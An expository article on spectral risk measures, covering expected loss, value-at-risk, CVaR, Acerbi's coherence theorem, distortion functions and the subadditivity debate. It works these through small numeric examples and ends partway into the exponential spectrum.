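# Spectral risk measures: weighting losses by their rank instead of averaging them equally

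## Expected loss and the distribution it averages

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number, so that a bank, an insurer or an engineer can compare it with other uncertain losses or set money aside to cover it. The most familiar risk measure is the expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. In many technical fields, "risk" now means this average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and some analysts accept no other meaning.

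The expected loss is the simplest spectral risk measure. Every measure in this family averages the possible losses after ranking them from best to worst, and can give the worse ones more weight than their probability alone would. Acerbi (2001) introduced the family for investment portfolios in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers have since adopted it.

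### A random loss and its quantiles

Let L be a loss of uncertain size, where a negative value is a gain. The cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the probability that L is at most x. Suppose L is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 14. Then F rises by 0.2 at each of these values, so it is 0.2 from 0 up to 1, and 0.8 from 3 up to 14, where it reaches 1.

The quantile function runs in the opposite direction. It takes a probability p between 0 and 1 and returns the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least p:

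q(p) = inf{x : F(x) ≥ p}.

The definition includes the words "smallest" and "at least" because F can jump. In the example, F(x) never equals exactly 0.5, but 2 is the smallest x with F(x) at least 0.5, so q(0.5) = 2. The quantile is 0 for p up to 0.2, 1 for p above 0.2 and up to 0.4, and 14 for p above 0.8. The graph of q is a staircase with five treads of equal width, whose heights are the five losses in sorted order. With n equally likely losses, q(p) is the loss in position ⌈np⌉ of the sorted list (np rounded up). *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for a model's losses on its training data. The level p is therefore a rank, running from the best cases near 0 to the worst near 1.

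### The mean as an equal-weight average of quantiles

The expected loss is the area under the quantile function:

E[L] = ∫₀¹ q(p) dp.

The staircase for the five losses shows this. The rectangle under each tread has width 0.2, and the areas add up to 0.2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 14) = 4, the ordinary mean.

To prove the identity in general, let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. By the definition of the quantile function, q(p) ≤ x exactly when p ≤ F(x). The probability that q(U) is at most x therefore equals the probability that U is at most F(x), which is F(x) because U is uniform. So q(U) has the same distribution as L, and hence the same mean. Since U is uniform, the mean of q(U) is the integral of q(p) from 0 to 1. The proof requires only that the loss have a mean; its distribution need not be smooth. Fuchs, Schlotter and Schmidt (2017), in *On Quantile Risk Measures and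 Their Domain*, obtain the identity as one case of a theorem about arbitrary weightings of the quantiles.

For a loss that is never negative, their theorem also gives E[L] as the integral of 1 − F(x), the probability of exceeding x, over all x from 0 upwards. This divides the same area in the other direction. In the example, the first three units of loss contribute 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and each of the eleven units between 3 and 14 contributes 0.2. The total is again 4, and 2.2 of it comes from those eleven units, which only the worst outcome reaches.

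The expected loss gives every quantile a weight of 1, which can be written explicitly in the integral: E[L] = ∫₀¹ 1 · q(p) dp. Replacing the 1 with another function φ(p), the spectrum, gives a different average of the same quantiles. The expected loss treats the best twentieth of cases and the worst twentieth alike, a choice people usually make without noticing. A standard example in machine learning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fits a model by minimising its average loss over the training examples. Mehta and colleagues describe the average there as an "often unquestioned modeling choice".

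### Two options

Suppose option A has the five losses above, and the alternative, option B, loses 4, 4, 5, 5 or 5, again with equal probability.

| Level p | Loss under A | Loss under B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 14 | 5 | +9 |
| Mean | 4 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

A is the better option by expected loss, although its worst loss is nearly three times B's. A loses 12 units less than B in total over the four lower levels and 9 units more at the top level, so it has the lower mean when all levels are weighted equally. The two means would be equal if A's worst loss rose to 17.

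The ranking is fairly sensitive to the weights, though. If the weight on the worst fifth rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the other four share the remaining 0.75 equally, both options score 4.625. With any more weight on the worst fifth, B becomes the better option. So whether A is better depends on how good the reasons are for weighting the levels equally.

### When the average is the right summary

One argument for the average assumes that someone faces the choice between A and B many times, with independent outcomes. By the weak law of large numbers, the average loss per round will almost certainly be as close to the expected loss as one likes, given enough rounds. The number needed can be large. A single loss has a standard deviation of about 5.1 under A and 0.5 under B, so chance can still affect which option has the smaller total after many rounds. Always choosing A produces the smaller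 total with a probability of about 88% after 100 rounds and above 99.9% after 1,000.

High and low losses can also offset each other within a single round. Suppose a company has five sites, and each suffers a different one of the five outcomes. The company then pays a certain total of 20 under A and 23 under B. One site loses 14 under A, but smaller losses at the other sites more than make up for it compared with B. Here the average captures everything the company should care about.

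These conditions often fail. Ray Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry on expected utility, points out that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and that it is unclear why facts about endless repetition should govern a choice made once. The trials may also depend on one another. For example, a failed course of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes the next course more likely to fail. The encyclopedia's entry on rival theories, also called *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), reports that long-run arguments have become somewhat less popular among decision theorists, who can argue instead from axioms about preference.

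In a single draw A still does better than B four times out of five. The doubt about A concerns the fifth case, because someone who draws once and loses 14 never gets the savings from the other four. A defender of the average can reply that the losses are on the wrong scale. If losing 14 is more than fourteen times as bad as losing 1, we should replace 14 with a larger number and average the corrected numbers. This reply is the starting point of expected utility theory.

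Ruin is a harder case because the average can be a poor guide even over unlimited repetitions. Suppose a gambler may stake any part of their wealth on a fair coin that returns three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Staking everything maximises expected wealth in each round. After ten rounds, the expectation is about 58 times the starting sum, yet the gambler has lost everything with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. The blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* uses repeated bets of this kind to show that maximising an expectation need not make a good total likely. When a gambler cannot stake more than they own, the usual remedy is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The essay *on expected utility part 1 skyscrapers and madmen* contrasts it with the plain long-run argument and presents it as the rule that does best over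 many such bets. For this coin, it means staking a quarter of one's wealth each time. Options A and B show the same problem on a small scale. A firm that starts each round with a reserve of 10 can survive B indefinitely, but has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten rounds of A.

The average also does not depend on who loses. If the five sites have five different owners who do not compensate one another, one of them loses 14 under A, and the others' better results do not offset that owner's loss. The encyclopedia's entry on risk, by Sven Ove Hansson, gives two cases with lives at stake. In the first, the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. Expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who minimizes expected deaths must choose the second option, however much they want to avoid a large disaster. In the other case,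 either one person faces a 0.9 probability of death or a hundred people face a probability of 0.01 each. Expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimizing them means exposing the one person.

Hansson treats both as objections to expected utility, but they need different fixes. Putting extra weight on the worst outcomes can reverse the first verdict, but not the second if the loss is the total number of deaths, because exposing the hundred gives a higher mean and a tail at least as bad. Capturing the unfairness requires ranking the people by their individual risk and putting the extra weight on the person who is worst off. Using a weighted average of quantiles always requires first choosing which distribution the quantiles come from.

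### Value-at-risk

Banks have long used a different summary, value-at-risk (VaR), which is a single quantile of the loss. The VaR at level 95% is q(0.95), the amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 95%. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, treat both the mean and VaR as weighted averages of quantiles, with VaR putting all of its weight on one level.

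VaR therefore does not depend on how large the losses beyond that level are. At the 75% level, option A has a VaR of 3 and option B has a VaR of 5. If the 14 in option A were 1,400, its VaR at 75% would still be 3, while its mean would rise from 4 to 281.2. A higher level helps in this example, since option A has a VaR of 14 at any level above 80%, but VaR still does not depend on the size of losses beyond the new level. The St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin tossed until it lands heads, gives an extreme example. When the game is turned into a loss, the loss is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each term adds 1 to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite, while the VaR at 95% is only 32.

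Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, attribute the problem with VaR to its measuring the *minimum* loss in the worst few per cent of cases. They found it strange that risk managers asked for this figure most often, and proposed using the average loss in those cases instead. That average is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall. A second defect of VaR is that the VaR of two positions together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs.

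The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, eventually replaced VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its rules on market risk. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) attributes the change to VaR's problem with combined positions, and *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) mainly to its neglect of the tail. Banks still use VaR for backtesting, which compares past forecasts with the losses that followed.

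### Losses and gains

Many of the formulas in the original papers are reversed. Acerbi worked with a portfolio's profit, so small values are bad, the worst cases sit near p = 0, and the spectrum falls as p rises. A minus sign in front of the integral turns the result back into a loss. Much of finance also works with gains, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward, usually does too. With losses, the worst cases sit near p = 1 and the spectrum rises. Dowd and colleagues use this convention and note that the difference is not substantive.

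If the gain is X = −L, the quantile of X at level p is minus the quantile of L at level 1 − p, except at the isolated points where the quantile function jumps. A spectrum φ(p) for gains becomes φ(1 − p) for losses, and confidence levels also change from p to 1 − p. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) uses gains, so it writes the old Basel measure, VaR at 99% of the loss, as VaR at 1%.

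Confusing the conventions for losses and gains can reverse the ranking of the two options. Applying the rising weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 to each option's five losses, sorted from smallest to largest, gives A a score of 5.5 and B a score of 4.75, so B is the safer choice. Copying the same weights in falling order from a paper on gains, without converting them, gives A 2.5 and B 4.45. The calculation then favours A, which has the worst outcome, because most of the weight falls on the smaller losses.

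## The definition of a spectral risk measure and its three conditions

The five rising weights that gave option A a score of 5.5 and option B a score of 4.75 followed no particular rule. A spectral risk measure derives its weights from a single function, the spectrum φ, which gives a weight to every level p between 0 and 1. The risk of a loss L is the weighted average of its quantiles:

ρ(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) q(p) dp.

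A function φ qualifies as a spectrum if it is never negative, never falls as p rises, and has an integral of one from 0 to 1. Pichler (2018), in *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures*, explains informally that higher losses should carry higher weights and that the weights in an average should add up to one. Any function that meets these conditions is allowed, and Acerbi found no purely financial reason to prefer one spectrum to another. He called φ the "risk aversion function" because investors can express their own attitude to risk by choosing its shape.

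### Computing the measure from a list of losses

With n equally likely losses, the quantile function is a staircase with treads of width 1/n, and the integral becomes a sum. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ … ≤ ℓₙ, and multiply each one by the total weight over its tread:

ρ(L) = σ₁ℓ₁ + σ₂ℓ₂ + … + σₙℓₙ, where σᵢ is the integral of φ from (i − 1)/n to i/n.

Take φ(p) = 2p, a straight line rising from 0 to 2. Its integral from 0 to p is p², so σᵢ = (2i − 1)/n². For the two options this gives:

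| Rank | Weight σᵢ | Loss under A | Weight × loss | Loss under B | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 3 | 0.84 | 5 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 14 | 5.04 | 5 | 1.80 |
| Total | 1 | | 6.40 | | 4.84 |

B is now the better option, although A has the lower expected loss. With this spectrum, the score is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws. The worse of two draws from A is 14 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is the weight in the last row.

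Acerbi computed the finite weights slightly differently, by evaluating φ at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and rescaling the results to add up to one. For φ(p) = 2p and five losses, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, and the scores are 6.0 and 4.8. The two methods agree more closely as n grows.

For some losses the integral is infinite. Any loss with a finite mean has a finite spectral risk if φ is bounded, but not necessarily if φ is unbounded. Pichler discusses φ(p) = 1/(2√(1 − p)), which is unbounded near p = 1. The loss with quantile function 1/√(1 − p) has a mean of 2, but its spectral risk under this φ is infinite because the product of the two functions is 1/(2(1 − p)), whose integral diverges.

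### The coherence axioms

The three conditions on φ match a list of requirements that other authors had drawn up without any spectrum in mind. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
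| Monotone | If L ≤ M in every case, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) | A loss that is never larger is never riskier |
| Subadditive | ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M) | Two losses together are no riskier than the two apart |
| Positively homogeneous | ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for h > 0 | Doubling every outcome doubles the risk |
| Translation-equivariant | ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a for a constant a | A certain extra loss of a adds exactly a |

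Translation equivariance lets us read ρ(L) as an amount of money. If option A has a risk of 6.40, setting aside 6.40 in cash reduces the risk of the whole position to zero.

Some familiar measures are not coherent. The standard deviation is not translation-equivariant, because adding a certain loss of 100 to an uncertain one does not change it. The mean plus two standard deviations is translation-equivariant but not monotone. For example, a free lottery ticket might pay 100 with a probability of 1%. Its loss has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of about 9.95, so its score is about 18.9. Owning nothing scores 0, so the measure rates the ticket as riskier than owning nothing, although the ticket can never lose money.

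### Acerbi's theorem

Acerbi proved that the weighted average ∫φ(p)q(p)dp is coherent if and only if φ is non-negative, non-decreasing and integrates to one. He circulated the proof as a working paper in 2001 and published it in a journal as *Spectral measures of risk* (2002). Changing φ at isolated points does not affect the integral, so strictly the conditions apply to the weight φ puts on intervals. The same theorem holds for n equally likely losses with weights σ₁ to σₙ, for every n. A risk manager who works with 500 simulated scenarios therefore has a coherent measure without taking a limit.

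Three of the axioms follow from the conditions on φ. Multiplying a loss by h multiplies every quantile by h, and so multiplies their weighted average by h. Adding a to the loss adds a to every quantile, and so to the weighted average if the weights total one. If L is never larger than M, no quantile of L is larger than the matching quantile of M, and non-negative weights preserve that order in the weighted averages.

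Subadditivity is harder to prove because the quantiles of L + M depend on how the two losses move together. The proof breaks the measure into CVaRs, each the average of the losses above a given level, and shows that every CVaR is subadditive.

The weights for φ(p) = 2p show how the first step works. They start at 0.04 and rise by 0.08 at each rank. We can build them up by giving 0.04 to all five losses, a further 0.08 to the worst four, a further 0.08 to the worst three, and so on. Each layer is a plain average over a group of worst losses, multiplied by the layer's total weight:

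| Group | Average loss under A | Total weight of the layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Worst four | 5 | 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 | 1.60 |
| Worst three | 6.33 | 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 | 1.52 |
| Worst two | 8.5 | 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Worst one | 14 | 0.08 | 1.12 |
| Total | | 1 | 6.40 |

For a general spectrum, the layer that begins at level α has a height equal to the rise of φ there, written dφ(α), and a width of 1 − α. Hence

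ρ(L) = φ(0)·E[L] + ∫₀¹ (1 − α)·CVaR_α(L) dφ(α).

A non-decreasing φ makes every layer's weight positive or zero. If φ decreased anywhere, at least one CVaR in the sum would have a negative weight, and the argument would no longer hold.

For the second step, Fuchs and colleagues use a formula for CVaR as a minimum:

CVaR_β(L) = the minimum over all numbers c of c + E[(L − c)⁺]/(1 − β),

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why it holds, write the expectation as the integral of (q(p) − c)⁺ over all p. Dropping the levels below β, and then dropping the plus sign, can only make this integral smaller, and what is left of the whole expression is exactly the average of q above β. No c can therefore give less than the CVaR, and c = q(β) gives the CVaR itself.

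Now take any two numbers x and y, and use c = x + y for the combined loss. Since (L + M − x − y)⁺ is at most (L − x)⁺ + (M − y)⁺, the CVaR of L + M is at most

x + E[(L − x)⁺]/(1 − β) + y + E[(M − y)⁺]/(1 − β).

Minimizing the right-hand side over x and y gives CVaR_β(L) + CVaR_β(M). A mixture of subadditive measures with non-negative weights is subadditive, which completes the proof of this half of the theorem.

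### What goes wrong without each condition

The other half of the theorem shows that no condition is dispensable. Acerbi did this with small examples, which he stated for gains.

*Negative weights.* If φ has a negative total weight between levels s and t, a loss can get worse while its score falls. Consider three states with probabilities s, t − s and 1 − t, and a loss that increases from each state to the next. Raising the middle loss by a small amount a, while keeping the order the same, leaves the loss at least as bad in every state. But the score falls, because it changes by a times the negative weight between s and t. For example, the weights −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 increase and total one, but they lower A's score by 0.1 if its best outcome worsens from 0 to 1.

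*Falling weights.* Suppose φ puts more weight on a short interval just below some level t than on an equally short interval just above it. Acerbi used four states, with the two short intervals as the probabilities of the middle states. One loss rises through all four. The other has its middle two values the wrong way round, so it partly offsets the first. With four equally likely states and weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the losses could be:

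| State | L | M | L + M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

L scores 3.4 and M, after sorting, scores 1.7, for a sum of 5.1, but their combination scores 5.3. If L and M rose together, the sorted totals would be 0, 3, 6 and 9. The offset between them changes the middle two totals to 4 and 5, which moves one unit of loss from the third rank to the second. This would ordinarily count as a reduction in risk, but it raises the score by 0.2 because the second rank has a weight of 0.4 and the third only 0.2.

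The integral of φ must equal one because adding a guaranteed loss of *a* raises the score by *a* times that integral. If the integral were 1.2, a guaranteed loss of 100 would count as 120.

### Value-at-risk and the two bonds

Value-at-risk puts all of its weight on one level, so the weight drops to zero just above that level. Two bonds that default independently illustrate the consequence. Each loses 100 with a probability of 4% and otherwise loses nothing.

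A single bond has a 96% probability of losing nothing, so its 95% VaR is 0. Both bonds survive with a probability of 0.96² = 92.16%, which is below 95%, so the VaR of the pair is 100 even though the individual VaRs sum to 0. VaR also discourages diversification here, because an investor who swaps one whole bond for half of each raises the VaR from 0 to 50.

The 95% CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. For one bond, these are the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the CVaR is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% are the 0.16% in which both bonds default and 4.84% in which one does. The CVaR is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2, well below the 160 obtained by adding the two bonds' separate CVaRs. Swapping one bond for half of each lowers the CVaR from 80 to 51.6.

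This result depends on defining CVaR as an average of quantiles. Some authors instead define it as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the VaR, and Acerbi warned that this version is not coherent when the distribution has jumps. For a single bond, the VaR is 0 and every outcome is at or above 0, so the conditional expectation is the mean, 4. For the pair, it is 8/0.0784, or about 102. This exceeds the sum of the separate figures, 8, by about 94, which is close to the excess of 100 under VaR.

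VaR fails to be subadditive only for some pairs of losses. If the losses are jointly normal, VaR at any level above 50% is subadditive, because it equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. It tends to fail for rare, large losses like those on the bonds.

### Distortion functions

After Acerbi had written his paper, Dirk Tasche pointed out to him that insurance mathematics already contained a very similar theorem. Shaun Wang had published it in the mid-1990s, before the concept of coherence reached finance. Wang started from the probability of exceeding each amount. An insurer can divide a policy into thin layers, and pays for the layer at height x only if the loss exceeds x. The expected cost of all the layers is the integral of 1 − F(x), the second formula for the mean in the previous section. To charge for risk, Wang's insurer first raises these probabilities with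 a distortion function g, which increases from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. For a loss that is never negative,

ρ(L) = ∫₀^∞ g(1 − F(x)) dx.

This is a spectral risk measure in another form. With n equally likely losses, all the layers within the gap between one loss and the next have the same probability of paying out. Regrouping the sum gives the i-th smallest loss a weight of g(1 − (i − 1)/n) − g(1 − i/n). As n grows, n times this weight approaches the slope of g, so φ(p) = g′(1 − p).

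The spectrum 2p corresponds to g(u) = 2u − u². Under option A, the probabilities that the loss exceeds 0, 1 and 2 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and g raises them to 0.96, 0.84 and 0.64. For the eleven units between 3 and 14, g raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.36. The total is 0.96 + 0.84 + 0.64 + 11 × 0.36 = 6.40, as before.

A rising spectrum means that the slope of g falls as u increases, so g is concave. For the 95% VaR, g is a step: it turns any probability above 5% into 1 and any other into 0. A default probability of 4% disappears, while the pair's 7.84% becomes a certainty. Strictly speaking, VaR has no spectrum, so Acerbi's theorem does not cover it. The theorem of Fuchs and colleagues does. They allow weightings with lumps at single levels and prove that the measure is subadditive exactly when the distortion has the right curvature, which is concave for g. (They distort F itself, so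 their condition reads "convex".)

### Which coherent measures are spectral

Many coherent measures are not spectral. Spectral measures are law-invariant, meaning that they depend only on the distribution of the loss under a single model. A bank might instead measure risk as the larger of two expected losses, one from a calm-market model and one from a crisis model. This measure is coherent, but it can give different scores to two positions with the same loss distribution in calm markets, because their expected losses in a crisis may differ.

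Spectral risk measures also add up exactly for comonotone losses, which always rise and fall together. Splitting option A's loss into the part up to 3 and the excess over 3 gives two comonotone losses: 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 11. With φ(p) = 2p, their risks are 2.44 and 3.96, which add up to A's 6.40. This works because the quantiles of comonotone losses add up at every level. Ekeland, Galichon and Henry (2021) argue that this is a natural requirement. If subadditivity reflects the benefit of hedging, then comonotone losses are the worst case because neither hedges the other.

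Not every law-invariant coherent measure is additive for comonotone losses. For five equally likely losses, one counterexample is the larger of two coherent measures, the average of the worst two losses and half the mean plus half the maximum. This measure is also coherent. It scores the comonotone losses 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 at 10 and 6, but scores their sum at 15 instead of 16. It therefore gives a diversification discount of 1, even though comonotone losses do not offset each other.

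Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that every coherent risk measure that is law invariant and exactly additive for comonotone losses is a single mixture of CVaRs. These measures are all spectral except those whose mixture gives positive weight to the largest possible loss itself, because no function φ can put positive weight on the single point p = 1. Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures*, call the whole class spectral, including these exceptions. Requiring the measure to be finite for every non-negative loss with a finite mean rules the exceptions out. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, credit Shapiro with the proof that a measure that meets this condition has a bounded spectrum.

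Under Kusuoka's main theorem, which drops the requirement about comonotone losses, every law-invariant coherent measure is the supremum, roughly the largest value, over some set of CVaR mixtures. Pichler notes that the supremum can be taken over spectral measures alone, since they can come as close as needed to placing a lump of weight on the maximum loss. The measure in the last example is the supremum over a set of two mixtures.

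The proof treats a spectrum's weights as probabilities. If the weights 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36 are assigned to A's five outcomes, the expected loss is largest when larger probabilities go to larger losses, so 6.40 is the highest expected loss among all 120 assignments. This gives a shorter proof of subadditivity for lists of losses, because L + M must use the same assignment for both parts, while L and M measured separately can each use their own worst assignment. Kusuoka began with Delbaen's theorem that a coherent measure is the highest expected loss over some set of probability models. If the measure is law-invariant, the set can also include every rearrangement of its models. The highest expected loss over a model and its rearrangements is a spectral measure.

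Delbaen's theorem needs a continuity condition, which law-invariant measures of this kind meet automatically. Tsukahara (2009) gives a simplified proof of this in *Some properties of distortion risk measures* and credits the result to Jouini and co-authors. The assumption that the probability space has no atoms is more important. It means that any event with positive probability can be split into less likely ones. If there are instead only two states, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, two different losses never have the same distribution, so every measure is trivially law-invariant. The expected loss under the wrong probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, is then both coherent and law-invariant. But it isn't spectral, because a spectral measure is never below the mean. For a loss of 1 in the less likely state and 0 in the other, it gives 0.1, while the true mean is 0.3.

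Kusuoka also showed that CVaR is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that is never below VaR at the same level. A regulator who wants a law-invariant coherent measure that is never below the 95% VaR must therefore require at least 80 against one of the bonds, even though its VaR is 0.

### The dispute over subadditivity

Subadditivity is the most contested of the four axioms. The argument for it is clearest for a clearing house, which guarantees trades and collects a deposit from each member to cover that member's losses:

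1. The risk measure sets the deposit, so ρ(L) is the smallest amount that makes the loss L acceptable to the clearing house.
2. If two members merge their accounts, the clearing house faces the loss L + M and holds both deposits.
3. The uncovered part of the combined loss is never more than the two uncovered parts would have been separately, since a surplus in one account can now pay for a shortfall in the other.
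4. A clearing house that accepted the separate accounts should therefore accept the merged one with the same total deposit. The merged account needs at most ρ(L) + ρ(M).

Subadditivity also matters in practice because, without it, members could lower their deposits by splitting their accounts. Under VaR, someone who owns both bonds would owe a deposit of 100 if they held them in one account, but nothing if they held each in a separate account.

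The third step is arithmetic, so critics question the assumption that a merger leaves the losses unchanged. Suppose two banks have capital of 10 each, and the first loses 30 while the second loses nothing. If they stay separate, the first bank fails, its creditors lose 20, and the second bank survives. If they merge, the combined bank fails and its creditors lose 10. Creditors as a group are better off, as the arithmetic guarantees. But the second bank's creditors now share a loss they would have escaped, and other banks that lent to the second bank may also fail.

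Defenders of the axiom can correctly reply that the merged bank's failure causes a further loss K, and that subadditivity concerns ρ(L + M), not ρ(L + M + K). The axiom supports a lower deposit for two portfolios in one account, but a supervisor who uses it to lower the capital requirement of two merging banks is assuming that K is zero. Regulators do not assume this for the largest banks, which have to hold extra capital because their failure would damage others.

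Another objection is that the capital requirement may fall too far. The clearing-house argument shows that the old total is enough, but a subadditive measure usually requires less than that. Suppose the two bonds default with a probability of 6% instead of 4%. The 95% CVaR of each is then 100, so separate accounts can never run short. The CVaR of the pair is 107.2, so if both bonds default, which has a probability of only 0.36%, 92.8 of the loss is uncovered. The merger therefore raises the expected uncovered loss from zero to about 0.33, but it also frees 92.8 of capital. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of capital and the harm done by a shortfall, and the coherence axioms don't determine either. A supervisor who finds the shortfall unacceptable can choose a spectrum with more weight near p = 1 and still satisfy the axioms.

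Critics of positive homogeneity point out that selling a large holding quickly pushes the price down, so a holding ten times as large can lose more than ten times as much. Doubling a position would then more than double its risk, which also violates subadditivity, since the doubled position is L + L. One reply is to include the cost of selling in the loss. The loss on a doubled holding is then a random amount larger than 2L, and the axioms apply to that amount without contradiction. Homogeneity only restricts how risk changes when a loss is multiplied, so losses can still grow faster than the size of the holding.

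The alternative is to weaken the axioms. Convexity requires only that a blend of two positions be no riskier than the same blend of their risks: ρ(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(M) for λ between 0 and 1. Diversification is still never penalized, but risk can grow faster than the size of a position. For positively homogeneous measures, convexity and subadditivity are equivalent, and Pichler states the axioms with convexity. The entropic risk measure, log(E[exp(γL)])/γ with γ > 0, is convex but not positively homogeneous. With γ = 1, an even chance of losing 0 or 1 has a risk of 0.62, and an even chance of losing 0 or 2 has a risk of 1.43, more than twice as much. Under any spectral measure, the risk would exactly double, because doubling a loss doubles all of its quantiles.

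## Expected loss, CVaR, exponential and other spectra compared

Acerbi's conditions allow many shapes of φ, but published work repeatedly uses the same few formulas. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, list six: CVaR, a mixture of CVaR with the mean, and the exponential, dual power, Wang and proportional hazard spectra. They define these for gains, but the versions below are for losses. With a risk-neutral parameter, each becomes φ(p) = 1, which gives the expected loss.

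φ(p) is the highest price worth paying, per unit of expected payout, for insurance that pays a small amount only in the cases ranked near level p, because each unit of expected payout lowers the spectral risk by φ(p). *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (Medina and Wei, 2026) applies this reasoning to catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer when its losses reach a certain layer. Investors charge 1 + τ per unit of expected payout. The insurer should keep lowering the point where the layer starts as long as the average of φ over the covered levels exceeds 1 + τ. If φ never exceeds 1 + τ, as with the constant spectrum and any positive τ, the insurer should issue no bond.

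### CVaR

CVaR at level β ignores the best cases, a share β of the total, and weights the rest equally:

φ(p) = 1/(1 − β) for p above β, and 0 below.

The height 1/(1 − β) makes the total weight one. CVaR equals the mean loss when β = 0 and approaches the largest possible loss as β approaches 1.

For option A at β = 0.5, the worst half of the cases consists of half of the tread at 2 and all of the treads at 3 and 14. The average is (0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 14)/0.5 = 7.2. The conditional mean at or above the median, which Acerbi warned against, includes the whole tread at 2, so it averages over the worst 60% of cases and gives (2 + 3 + 14)/3 = 6.33.

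The formula from the proof of subadditivity gives the same 7.2 as a minimum:

CVaR_β(L) = min over c of c + E[(L − c)⁺]/(1 − β).

Siburg (2026), in *Dependence measures as spectral risk measures*, credits it to Rockafellar and Uryasev. Think of c as a reserve. Each unit of reserve costs 1, and each unit of expected loss beyond the reserve costs 1/(1 − β), which is 2 here. For option A:

| Reserve c | Expected loss beyond c | Total cost |
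|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 14 | 0 | 14.0 |

A slightly larger reserve saves money as long as the probability that the loss exceeds it is above 1 − β. The cheapest reserve is therefore the VaR at level β, and its cost is the CVaR. The formula does not require sorting the losses, so someone choosing a portfolio can minimise over the portfolio and the reserve c together.

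One criticism of CVaR is that its spectrum is flat above β, so it weights all losses in the tail equally. At β = 0.6, option A scores 8.5, the average of 3 and 14, and so does an option with equally likely losses of 0, 1, 2, 8.5 and 8.5. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures*, conclude that CVaR suits only a user who is risk-neutral between better and worse outcomes in the tail. Dowd and colleagues go further and replace Acerbi's condition on φ with the requirement that it strictly increase, which excludes CVaR. This seems too strong, since a CVaR user at β = 0.5 would still pay up to 7.2 to be rid of option A, well above its mean of 4. That user is indifferent only to how losses are spread within the tail. Moghimi and Ku object to the zero weight below β, because two options with the same tail then score the same however much they differ elsewhere.

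### The exponential spectrum

The exponential spectrum avoids both the flat top and the zero weights. It follows from requiring φ to grow at a constant proportional rate k as the level rises: φ′(p) = kφ(p). The solutions are φ(p) = C·exp(kp), and their total weight is C(exp(k) − 1)/k. Setting this to one gives

φ(p) = k·exp(kp)/(exp(k) − 1).

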